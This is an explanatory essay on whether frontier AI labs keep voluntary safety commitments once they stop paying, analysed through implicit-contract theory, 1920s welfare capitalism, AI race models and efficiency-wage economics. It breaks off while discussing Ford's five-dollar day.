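# How durable are AI labs' safety commitments when they are kept because they pay?

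## What AI labs promise, and what it means for a promise to pay

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse, to publish what they find and, in extreme cases, to hold a model back. Such a promise is a voluntary safety commitment if no law required the lab to make it. Most of these measures began as voluntary commitments, but California and the European Union have since made some of them, mainly disclosure, legally required.

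Labs also have commercial reasons to make these promises. A reputation for care can help a lab hire researchers who worry about AI and sell to customers who fear a scandal, and it may persuade governments that new rules can wait. The promises may still be sincere, but it's unclear whether labs will keep them once they are no longer good for business.

### What the labs do

The promises cover a fairly standard set of practices, which differ a good deal in cost and in who would notice if a lab stopped them.

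Before releasing a model, and sometimes during training, a lab's staff and outside specialists test it for dangerous capabilities. The most common concerns in the labs' policies are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or automate AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, last updated December 2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Testing takes staff, computing power and weeks of time, and the delay matters more to a lab in a race than to one with a comfortable lead.

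Misuse filters work after a model is released. A second, smaller program checks what the user types and what the model writes back, and blocks the exchange if it looks like help with a nerve agent, for example. Under the October 2024 plans recorded on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) page, the filter updates its assessment word by word as the answer appears, and slower programs review conversations afterwards. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Filters also need extra computing, which costs the lab money on every query.

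A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's filters, so labs promise to secure them. Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access, to grant it only temporarily, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Labs also publish reports on their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls model cards the main form of such disclosure. A model card comes out with a new model and describes its abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Outside review goes further, because someone other than the lab does the testing or checks the lab's account of it. Under a change made in April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, may request an external review of the lab's risk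 reports.

Promises about safety research budgets are less specific. Labs have promised to prioritize research on AI's risks and to devote "sufficient resources" to their commitments, but the joint pledges name no sum, so a lab could halve its safety research without contradicting their wording.

The most expensive promise is to keep a model off the market, or to stop developing it, until the safeguards are good enough. It is also less common than the others. All twelve policies that METR compared included safeguards against misuse, and eleven covered the security of model weights, while nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

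### Where the promises are written down

AI labs have made most of these commitments in one of three ways. The first is a set of pledges that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them under the headings of safety, security and trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024. The administration called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covering the same ground came into force, but nobody set a penalty for breaking them or created a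 way to monitor them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

The second set of pledges dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organizations, this time including Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati ones, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They added that their approaches might evolve, and that they would explain any changes publicly.

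Safety frameworks are the third vehicle and by far the most detailed. In a framework, a lab links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. Bengio and colleagues call this an "if-then" commitment. For example, if a model can help novices make and use a chemical or biological weapon, the lab will tighten security, restrict use and monitor it in real time. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Seoul signers that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Each lab writes its own framework and can change it unilaterally. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, the first from September 2023.

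AI companies keep making new safety pledges. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The four-point plan centers on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signers have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). In early December, several leading developers endorsed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). "Morally binding" is a fair description of nearly all these pledges, because a company that breaks one risks embarrassment, and perhaps worse,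 but usually can't be taken to court for it.

### Why a lab might keep its word

A lab can keep a promise out of conviction, because its leaders or staff believe the practice prevents harm and would want it even at a loss. It can also keep a promise because an existing law requires it, or for profit, because the practice brings in more than it costs, counting its effects on customers, recruits, investors and the goodwill of officials. A lab that behaves well so that legislators won't pass new laws is also acting for profit, because it is protecting its future earnings.

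The line between voluntary commitments and legal duties is a little blurred. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. If enough labs adopt a practice voluntarily, a lab without it may be liable for damages. Legal duties can also be withdrawn. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some duties on developers, but his successor's administration rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place.

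It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab keeps a safety commitment to prevent harm or to make money. Someone who fears that terrorists will steal a model wants its weights locked up, but so does someone who cares only about money, since the weights are the product and a thief could sell them to a rival. A well-guarded data center is therefore poor evidence for either motive.

Suppose a misuse filter costs a lab $20 million a year and earns it $30 million in contracts from buyers who insist on having one. A lab with no interest in safety would keep the filter, and so would a lab willing to run it at a loss. If many of those buyers then stop insisting and the filter earns only $10 million, only the committed lab will keep it. Before that change, an observer could not have told the two labs apart by their conduct, even over many years.

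Asking labs why they keep their safety commitments does not help much, because a lab motivated by safety would give the same answer as one motivated by profit. Their political positions don't settle the question either. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American labs are warning of AI's dangers just as cheaper Chinese models, with weights anyone can download, erode their commercial edge. Rules that burdened those competitors would suit a lab whether it feared AI or the competition, and a lab may well have both fears.

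Better disclosure would reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior. At present, it can be hard to tell even whether a lab kept its word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve published frameworks and found much of the wording too vague to establish whether a lab had complied.

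This is why shocks are informative. When a practice no longer pays, the lab's motives conflict and it has to choose between them. Google is a small example. After employees protested against its work on a military project in 2018, it announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it withdrew the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, as Wildeford recounts.

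How a lab responds to such a shock is evidence of why it kept a practice, sometimes strong evidence, but not quite proof. A lab whose leaders sincerely believe in a practice might still drop it in a crisis, because they think a bankrupt lab protects nobody or that holding back alone is pointless once everyone else has gone ahead. A purely commercial lab might keep a practice at a loss for a year or two because it expects the buyers to come back. Motives also vary within a lab, since some employees joined because of its safety promises and others have sales targets.

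### Two kinds of shock

A competitive shock is a change in rivals' behavior that makes a lab lose more sales, talent or lead time by keeping a safety practice. For example, a lab might spend six weeks testing each model before release. While it is half a year ahead of everyone else, it loses little by waiting. If a rival then cuts its own testing to a few days and releases an equally good model, every further week of testing sends customers elsewhere. The lab is as rich as before and its tests are as useful, but it now loses more by running them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as a structural pressure on voluntary commitments, because rivals can undercut a lab by spending less on safety.

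A financial shock is a fall in revenue or funding that leaves a firm short of cash or unsure of surviving. For example, investors might refuse to give more money to a lab that has nine months of cash left and whose safety researchers are working on something that may produce results in three years. Cutting the safety team then becomes an obvious way to save money, even though no competitor has done anything.

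Competitive pressure and a shortage of cash can occur together, and one can cause the other, but they don't necessarily threaten the same practices. A lab is most likely to cut extra weeks of testing when a rival is close behind, and its research budget when cash is short. If it faces only competitive pressure, it could well afford to leave that budget untouched.

### An earlier case: welfare capitalism

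Frontier labs are too young to have been through many shocks, so it helps to look at older promises of a similar kind. In the 1920s, some large American employers practiced welfare capitalism, voluntarily giving factory workers benefits such as pensions, insurance and paid vacations, along with greater job security and some representation in running the plant. *Did American Welfare Capitalists Breach their Implicit Contracts?* (Moriguchi 2003) estimates that by the end of the decade at least 200 firms, employing about 15 percent of the country's production workers, had comprehensive programs. Leading employers defended the programs as good business. Herbert Hoover's Commerce Department encouraged the movement, according to the historian Zieger, and some academics thought trade unions were all but finished.

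These promises resemble the labs' mainly in their legal standing. Employers could change or abolish the benefits as they pleased, and courts sided with them when workers sued. The economist John R. Commons wrote that an employer's pledge "rested on the integrity of the company alone" (quoted in Moriguchi, *Implicit Contracts, the Great Depression, and Institutional Change*, 2003). During the Depression, most of the leading firms broke their promises to blue-collar workers. Historians still disagree about why employers had made them. Some think employers wanted to keep unions out, others that they wanted to make their firms more efficient, and the evidence from the good years fits both explanations.

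The comparison has limits. The Depression was above all a financial shock, so it is a better guide to what labs would do when short of money than to what they would do under pressure from a rival. The employers also made their promises to their own factory workers, who could slow down, quit or join a union if the company cheated them. Most of the people an AI lab's safeguards protect have no dealings with the lab.

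Even so, the record is useful because it is detailed enough to examine program by program. Employers behaved differently from one another, and a single firm often kept some promises and broke others. A lab in trouble could likewise keep guarding its weights, since theft would hurt it in any year, and keep publishing model cards, which are cheap and which outsiders would miss at once, while it shortened its testing and let its safety researchers go. Asking whether the lab as a whole is trustworthy would obscure these differences. For each practice, we need to know what it costs under a given shock, what it earns, and who could make the lab regret dropping it.

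## Theory: when a promise no court enforces is worth keeping

Through most of the 1920s, large employers honored promises that they were free to cancel. Economists explain this with implicit contracts, promises that courts will not enforce but that firms keep because they would lose future cooperation by breaking them. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) show in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* that these contracts hold only if the two sides together gain more from continuing than from parting. Otherwise, neither side has anything to lose by cheating. If there is a gain, they can divide it in almost any way, including by setting wages above the market rate (efficiency wages).

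### A firm and its workers

Moriguchi analyzes welfare capitalism with a repeated game adapted from Kanemoto and Macleod (1989), *Optimal labor contracts with non-contractible human capital*. A firm lasts forever and each worker lives for two periods, so there are always both young and old workers. A young worker can make the effort to learn skills that raise his output a period later. The firm can see whether he has learned them but could not prove it to a judge, so a court could not enforce a contract that rewards learning. Instead the firm promises him a job for both periods, and extra pay in the second if he learns.

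Once the worker has learned, the firm has what it wanted and could keep the extra pay for itself. If the game were played only once, it would do so. The worker would expect this and not learn, leaving both worse off.

Repetition helps because younger workers see whether the firm keeps its promises. If the firm cheats, its current and future workers slack off, stop learning and join outside unions. So the firm has to weigh what it would save by cheating today against what it would lose later.

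The comparison fits on one line if the game is stripped down. Let B be what other people's cooperation is worth to the firm each year, and c the yearly cost of keeping the promise. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to next year's profit relative to this year's. A firm that keeps its promise earns B − c every year. Next year's profit counts d times as much as this year's, the following year's d² times, and so on, which adds up to (B − c)/(1 − d). A firm that breaks its promise saves c and still collects B this year, because nobody has reacted yet. After that, cooperation ends for good and it collects nothing. Keeping the promise pays if

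(B − c)/(1 − d) ≥ B, or, rearranged, d ≥ c/B.

Suppose cooperation is worth $10 million a year and the promise costs $6 million a year. The threshold discount factor is 0.6. A healthy firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values keeping its word at $4 million/0.1 = $40 million and breaking it at $10 million, so it keeps the promise. If the same firm has a 40 percent chance of failing before next year, its discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, because it earns next year's profit only if it survives. Keeping the promise is then worth $4 million/0.46, or about $8.7 million, which is less than the $10 million from breaking it, so the firm breaks it.

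The formula also explains why generous promises are fragile. At 0.54 the firm would still keep a promise that cost $5 million. In Moriguchi's fuller model, the threshold also rises with the size of the promised pay, and it falls as workers' skills become more valuable. She suggests that small firms rarely offered such programs because they were less financially stable and so less able to make a believable promise.

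### Internal enforcement

Some firms make their own promises harder to break by using internal enforcement, which means arrangements inside the firm that make a breach visible or damaging to the firm. Moriguchi's examples from the 1920s include pension money set aside in advance, rules printed in employee handbooks, and joint committees of managers and workers. Standard Oil of New Jersey gave every employee a printed copy of its labor policy so that they could hold the company to it.

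One way these arrangements work is by making a breach expensive at once. A firm that has already paid into a pension fund, and can't take the money back, saves less by canceling the pensions. Call this immediate loss P. Breaking the promise now brings in only B − P, and the threshold becomes

d ≥ (c − P)/(B − P).

With P at $2 million, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 4/8 = 0.5, so the struggling firm, at 0.54, now keeps its promise. The firm needs about a 56 percent chance of surviving the year for the promise to be worth keeping, down from about 67 percent. If P were as large as c, the firm would keep its promise even if it had no future, which is roughly what a court achieves when it can order payment in full.

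The other way is to make a breach visible. The basic formula assumes that everyone notices within a year. If it takes n years, the cheating firm collects B for n years instead of one, and the condition tightens to dⁿ ≥ c/B. For the healthy firm at 0.9, the left side is 0.66 after four years and 0.59 after five. So a patient, solvent firm that faces no shock will cheat if it expects to get away with it for five years. This is worrying for AI labs, given how vague Stelling and colleagues found their frameworks.

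So a firm may benefit from giving its workers some power over it, even though employers are often thought to do best by keeping workers divided. Workers who can't share information can't punish a broken promise together, and they are less likely to believe a firm they can't punish. Moriguchi interprets the elected employee representation plans of the period partly in this way, although management paid for the plans and they could only give advice.

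### What each kind of shock does

A financial shock lowers the discount factor, d, by raising the chance of bankruptcy. Once d drops below the threshold, management stops honoring the contract. Moriguchi applies this argument to the Depression and tests two predictions on the records of fourteen companies. Among firms with equal internal enforcement, those hit harder should break more promises, and among firms hit equally hard, those with stronger enforcement should break fewer.

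A competitive shock raises c without changing d. Suppose rivals cut their safety testing, and the sales a lab loses by continuing to test raise the cost of its promise from $6 million to $9.5 million a year for the foreseeable future. The threshold rises to 0.95. Even the healthy firm, with d at 0.9, now breaks its promise, because keeping it is worth only 0.5/0.1 = $5 million, against $10 million for breaking it. Modest internal enforcement doesn't change this. An immediate loss of $2 million for breaking the promise, which was enough to make the firm on the verge of bankruptcy keep its promise, lowers the threshold only to 0.94. The loss would have to be $5 million for the healthy firm to keep its promise.

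So a promise that would survive a cash crisis might not survive a race, or vice versa. Some evidence suggests that competition erodes unwritten agreements. *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2021) studied informal arrangements between coffee farmers and the mills that buy from them. Where mills faced more competition, these arrangements were rarer, and the mills used less of their capacity and had higher processing costs. The coffee trade is very different from AI, and in it the farmers may be the ones tempted to cheat, since a farmer who lets down one mill can sell to another.

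Whether the firm keeps its promise depends heavily on how long the shock lasts. Suppose the cost jumps for one year and then returns to $6 million. By keeping its promise through that year, the firm preserves future profits worth d(B − c)/(1 − d), which for the healthy firm is 0.9 × 4/0.1 = $36 million. It will therefore accept a cost of up to $36 million that year, six times the usual amount. The firm would keep its promise through a one-year rise to $30 million but break it if the cost rose permanently to $9.5 million.

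But with $10 million coming in from cooperation and $36 million going out, the firm has to find $26 million from savings or lenders. If it has no savings and nobody will lend, it can't pay more than $10 million, however large its future profits would be. A financial shock can therefore cause a firm to break its promise in two ways, by making it less likely to receive those profits and by cutting off the cash it needs until then.

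Borrowing does not fully solve the problem either. *Morale and Debt Dynamics* (Barron, Li and Zator, 2022) models a manager who must repay a creditor and motivate a worker out of the same limited funds. If the manager can divert revenue, debt makes him less willing to pay promised rewards, and the worker responds with less effort. The paper also finds that firms with more debt relative to their assets tend to have lower morale, wages and productivity. This correlation fits the model, but it may also arise because weak firms borrow more.

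### Why expecting a breach can cause one

Suppose the healthy firm's workers wrongly decide that it is about to cheat them. They stop making an effort, so the $10 million from cooperation disappears. The firm is now paying $6 million a year and getting nothing in return, so it stops paying, and the workers conclude that they were right.

The game has more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Moriguchi points out that whenever the implicit contract is an equilibrium, so is an arrangement of short jobs, basic wages and little training. Both sides prefer the implicit contract, but management can't choose it unilaterally because the outcome depends on what workers believe. Company picnics and athletic teams may therefore have served a commercial purpose by helping to signal goodwill. The importance of workers' beliefs may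 also explain why Eastman Kodak kept to its profit-sharing formula in good years and bad, since its managers feared that workers would see any change as breaking a deal.

Distrust can also spread from one firm to others. Workers who can't tell whether their employer is trustworthy may judge it by what other employers have done, so a few prominent breaches could undermine sound promises elsewhere. Customers and recruits might likewise stop rewarding an AI lab's safety promises after a rival breaks one.

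Laboratory experiments support the point that people don't always keep a promise that is worth keeping. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In the repeated versions the game ends at random, so the chance of another round acts as the discount factor. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that once players had played fifteen such games, about 20 percent would open by cooperating if the chance of another round was one in ten, half if it was even, and 81 percent if it was nine in ten. Yet with those payoffs cooperation can be sustained at any chance above one in three. A firm that only just clears the threshold, like the struggling firm with a discount factor of 0.54 and a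 threshold of 0.5, might therefore well fail to keep its promise.

Another weakness of the simple model is its assumption that a breach ends cooperation forever. MacLeod and Malcomson note that both sides still stand to gain from working together after a breach, so a threat never to do so is hard to believe. The firm's incentive to keep its promise then depends on how long it would lose cooperation. If the healthy firm would lose it for just one year, cheating would bring in $10 million now and a restored relationship worth 0.81 × 40 = $32.4 million. That total of $42.4 million exceeds the $40 million from honesty, so the firm would cheat. If it would lose cooperation for two years, the total would be $39.2 million and it would stay honest.

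Once trust is gone, the two sides may turn to an explicit contract, which a court or arbitrator can enforce. In Moriguchi's account, they tie pay to things an outsider can check, such as seniority, job grades and skill certificates, instead of to loyalty or good work. This is better than having no agreement but generally worse than the implicit contract at its best, because the checkable things are only stand-ins for what the parties care about. Moriguchi argues that breaches by major American employers in the Depression led to explicit contracts and legal enforcement. A similar move in AI would favor duties that a court can easily verify, such as publishing a report, over duties that are much harder to verify, such as testing a model thoroughly.

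### Pledges in a development race

Unlike firms and workers, who want something from each other, rival AI developers mostly want to be first, so their promises to each other need a different model. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers one.

Two teams race for a large prize that takes about 100 steps to reach at normal speed. At each step, a team works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs something and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing and, in the main example, proceeds at speed 1.5. The first team to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. A team that has worked unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it gained.

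Without pledges, the outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. Two unsafe teams reach the prize in two thirds of the time, so they do better than two safe teams if the chance of disaster is below one third and worse if it is above. But an unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, and that gain outweighs the danger until the risk reaches about 78 percent. Between one third and 78 percent, the teams face a dilemma in which they still cut corners even though both would do better if both were safe.

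Han and colleagues then let the teams sign a safety pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both sign. A team that refuses may cut corners without penalty, but if a team signs and cheats, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed itself. In the model, some teams sign and keep the pledge, and some of these also punish cheats. Others sign and cheat. Teams that refuse to sign either take risks or work safely anyway. Teams copy whichever strategies are doing well, and Han and colleagues calculate which come to dominate.

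With pledges available, the outcomes are close to what is best for the teams collectively. When risk is low, teams that openly refuse to sign prevail and the race moves quickly. In the lower part of the dilemma range, signers who punish cheats prevail. At higher risks, most teams work safely without signing anything. Penalizing every unsafe team, signer or not, does worse in this model because strong penalties suppress risk-taking even where it benefits both teams, and penalties that hurt the punisher as much as the offender leave a lot of unsafe work in the dilemma range. The pledge helps partly because a team that refuses to sign reveals that it plans to cut corners, and signers respond by cutting corners too. Signers in this model behave as if they had the competitor clause found in some labs' frameworks, which makes a commitment depend on what rivals do.

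The paper's case for voluntary pledges depends on sanctions, though its title could be read as arguing that pledges can replace regulation. Han and colleagues call sanctions "essential", and the sanction in their main example is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest team. When an institution punishes only half as hard, the pledge does less good in the dilemma range, and when punishing hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats remain. Without any sanction, a team could sign, benefit from its rival's caution and race ahead. The White House pledges of 2023 carried no sanction, so this model gives little reason to expect them to hold in a close race.

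### Can a race restrain itself?

In a more recent paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are less pessimistic about doing without formal sanctions. They model two firms that care only about profit and choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

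If this risk is low enough, the firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which they keep pace with safety research forever. If it is high enough, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing flat out no longer is. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, much as it does for a firm and its workers. In a worked example from this middle range, if the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing down temporarily than by racing. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

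Restraint here depends on the threat that a rival will start racing again, a punishment that needs no court. Patience helps, as it does in the simple model, because an impatient firm cares less about a disaster that might come later. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally for long enough before its rival finds out, it builds a lead that no retaliation can take away, and pacing breaks down at intermediate levels of risk. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators inside the labs, who could report on models before release.

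The two race models differ mainly in whom a disaster hurts. In Han and colleagues' model, it ruins the team that took the risk, so a careful rival has little to fear from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it ruins everyone, so even a selfish leader has a reason to hold back. Labs could face either situation. A leaked customer database is mostly one company's problem, whereas an AI-assisted attack that led governments to shut down the industry would be a problem for every lab.

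People in an experiment did respond to each other's recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a short race in pairs, again with unsafe steps 1.5 times as long as safe ones. Their planned tests found no significant effect from raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent, or from players' general appetite for risk. Further analysis found that players were more likely to take an unsafe step after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Because these comparisons were unplanned, the findings need repeating. But they suggest that a lab's caution may depend more on what its nearest rival just did than on how dangerous the work is. Fernández Domingos and Han note that earlier race models often left out strategies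 that respond to a rival's moves.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the public. A lab's safeguards mostly protect people who, unlike Moriguchi's workers, cannot punish it directly, and leaving them out affects which outcomes the race models count as good. Han and colleagues treat cutting corners as collectively best at a 30 percent chance of disaster because they count only the developers' gains and losses. Counting harm to the public as well could change that conclusion.

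The formula also omits conviction, which is easy to add. Suppose the healthy firm's leaders would pay $1 million a year to keep the practice only because they think it is right. In the lasting competitive shock, this lowers the effective cost from $9.5 million to $8.5 million and the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, so a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its promise. When the commercial case is close, a small amount of conviction can decide the outcome. But outsiders can't observe a firm's conviction or its discount factor, so the formula is better at predicting whether a shock makes a promise easier or harder to keep than when a particular lab will break it.

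Finally, the simple model has one promise, which the firm keeps or breaks entirely. A lab makes many, and it can trim a six-week test to four weeks without abandoning it. Whether it keeps a promise can then depend on whether people judge its promises separately. Suppose the struggling firm at 0.54 has made two promises, each of which brings in $10 million a year. One costs $2 million a year and the other $6 million. If people judge them separately, the firm keeps the cheap one and breaks the expensive one. If people treat any breach as a breach of both, breaking them brings in $20 million now, while keeping both is worth 12/0.46, or about $26 million, so the firm keeps both. Customers and employees who overlook a lab's minor breaches can therefore make it more likely to break its major promises.

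## Efficiency wages: theory, field evidence and what happens in a slump

In the simple theory of unenforced promises, a firm keeps its word if its discount factor is at least c/B, where c is the cost of keeping the promise and B is the value of the cooperation the firm gets in return. Usually c is fairly easy to estimate. B is harder to estimate, and it can change because much of that cooperation comes from the firm's own staff, whom the firm has more reason to please when they could easily find work elsewhere.

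Economists have studied this mainly through efficiency wages, the above-market pay that some firms find profitable. They began by asking why unemployed people can't get jobs by offering to work for less than those who have them, a puzzle that *Efficiency Wage Theories* (Katz, 1986) describes as long-standing. Employers who turn down cheaper labor presumably expect to lose by accepting it.

There are four standard explanations for efficiency wages. High pay may deter shirking, because a worker with an unusually good job has more to lose if fired. It may cut turnover, which saves the expense of hiring and training replacements. It may attract better applicants, since the most capable people tend to have other offers and a low wage draws mostly those who don't. Or workers may see generous pay as a gift and respond with effort and goodwill, an idea called gift exchange and associated with the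 economist George Akerlof.

The same reasoning applies to any costly practice that employees value, including a safety program at an AI lab. But the four explanations imply different outcomes in a slump.

### The shirking model

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) model workers who dislike effort and firms that can check on them only occasionally, firing anyone caught shirking. If every firm paid the same and there were no unemployment, a fired worker could immediately get an identical job, so everyone would shirk. One firm could prevent this by paying more than the others. Once all firms raise wages, none has that advantage, but the higher wages also reduce the number of jobs. Workers are then deterred from shirking because they would spend time unemployed if fired.

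Workers make an effort if

w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(bN/(N − L) + r).

Here w is the wage, z is a worker's income while unemployed, and e is the amount of money that would just compensate him for his effort. The firm catches shirkers at a yearly rate q. Jobs end for unrelated reasons, such as a family move, at a yearly rate b. N is the number of workers and L is the number in work, so N/(N − L) is 1 divided by the unemployment rate. Workers discount the future at rate r.

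The condition comes from comparing what a shirker gains with what he risks. He saves e a year and loses his job at a yearly rate q, so he will work only if the job is worth at least e/q more to him than unemployment. That extra value is the yearly benefit of having the job, w − e − z, divided by r + b + a, where a is the rate at which unemployed people find work. A higher a makes the job less valuable to him because he could find another sooner. When unemployment is steady, as many people leave jobs as find them, so bL = a(N − L). Substituting for a gives the condition.

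Suppose z = 0, e = 1, q = 0.5, b = 0.1 and r = 0.05. The job then has to be worth 2 more than unemployment. With 5 percent unemployment, the wage must be at least 1 + 2 × (0.1/0.05 + 0.05) = 5.1. With 10 percent it must be at least 3.1, and with 25 percent at least 1.9. The required wage falls because a fired worker would take longer to find another job, about six months on average at 5 percent unemployment and more than three years at 25 percent.

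A firm that could watch its workers constantly would pay a wage of just 1, enough to compensate them for their effort. Anything above that is a premium for good behavior, which falls from 4.1 to 0.9 in the slump, a drop of more than three quarters. Catching shirkers twice as often would also lower the wage the firm needs to pay, to 3.05 at 5 percent unemployment.

Wages would not fall immediately, though. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a firm gains from cutting wages only as unemployment rises, so wages lag the slump and firms shed workers in the meantime.

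Penalties other than unemployment could also deter shirking. A worker could post a bond and forfeit it if the firm caught him shirking, or accept low pay now in return for high pay later, which works in much the same way. But under these arrangements the firm would gain by accusing him falsely, or by firing him just before the high pay began. According to Shapiro and Stiglitz, a reputation for honesty restrains the firm only partly, because applicants often don't know an employer's record and can't tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. The implicit contracts of the 1920s had the same weakness, and printed rules and joint committees were attempts to fix it.

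Shapiro and Stiglitz think their model matters most in low-paid, low-skilled, blue-collar work. Skilled people have reputations of their own to protect, so they may work hard even if they could easily find another job. The model therefore describes a well-known AI researcher poorly. How much a lab must do to keep that researcher still depends on how many rivals are hiring, but that is because the researcher might leave rather than because they might shirk.

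### Why employers avoid pay cuts

The turnover and recruitment explanations predict the same direction of change as the shirking model. In a slump fewer people quit and good applicants are plentiful, so a firm gains less from paying above the market wage and can reduce the premium.

Morale theories hold that workers judge their pay against what they feel entitled to, which usually includes what they earned last year. A cut offends them even if no other firm is hiring. They may have to stay, but they can work less hard, stop helping colleagues, or leave when the economy recovers.

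Bewley (1999) tested these ideas in *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* by interviewing more than 300 businesspeople, labor leaders and advisers to the unemployed in the northeastern United States during the recession of the early 1990s. Managers told him they avoided pay cuts mainly because cuts would damage morale and drive away their best people. Many preferred layoffs because workers hurt by a pay cut would still be at the company. Few managers said they relied on the fear of unemployment to make people work. They also thought employees soon got used to a raise and regarded it as their due.

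This is fairly damaging to the shirking model as a description of how managers think, but less so as a prediction, because fear of dismissal could affect workers whether or not their manager intended it. Managers may also prefer an explanation that makes them sound considerate. And wages can hold up in a slump because firms lay off their least productive workers first, and those who remain are worth their old pay.

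Employers had similar worries about withdrawing benefits. Moriguchi reports that those who ran welfare programs in the 1920s feared that ending them would hurt morale, provoke labor disputes and make recruiting harder. Many ended the programs anyway during the Depression, so the fear can't have been decisive.

### Ford's five-dollar day

The most famous efficiency wage is Henry Ford's. In January 1914 his company announced that it would pay qualifying workers at least $5 for an eight-hour day, up from a minimum of about $2.34 for nine hours. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) uses the company's archives and earlier histories to examine whether the raise paid off and, if so, how.

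Ford lacked workers who would come in every day and keep up with the new assembly line. In 1913 it employed 13,623 men on average and lost 50,448, a turnover rate of 370 percent. On a typical day one worker in ten was absent. Of the roughly 7,300 men who left that March, 71 percent hadn't resigned. The company assumed they had quit after they missed five days in a row. Yet applicants were never scarce. Men were already lining up outside the plant before the raise, and a week after the announcement 12,000 came in a blizzard and the police turned a fire hose on them.

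The company expected the plan to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its projected profit. But profits rose from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914 and $40.3 million in 1915, while the price of a Model T kept falling. Ford later called the raise "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Turnover dropped to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915. Absenteeism fell from 10 percent in October 1913 to 2.5 percent a year later. Raff and Summers estimate that productivity rose by 40 to 70 percent.

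Ford was installing assembly lines at the same time as the raise, so comparing productivity before and after can't fully separate the effect of the raise from that of the machinery. But the company was also making more of its own parts, which took extra labor and so hides some of the productivity gain. The local recession may explain up to half of the drop in turnover between 1913 and 1914.

Raff and Summers then tested the four explanations. Recruitment doesn't explain the raise, because Ford was dividing the work into tasks that a newcomer could learn in minutes and had little use for experienced machinists. Turnover explains only a little of it. Training a replacement cost about $30, so even the steep fall in turnover saved only around 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 percent of what the raise cost. High turnover must have had other costs, such as those of not knowing how many men would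 arrive each morning, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap.

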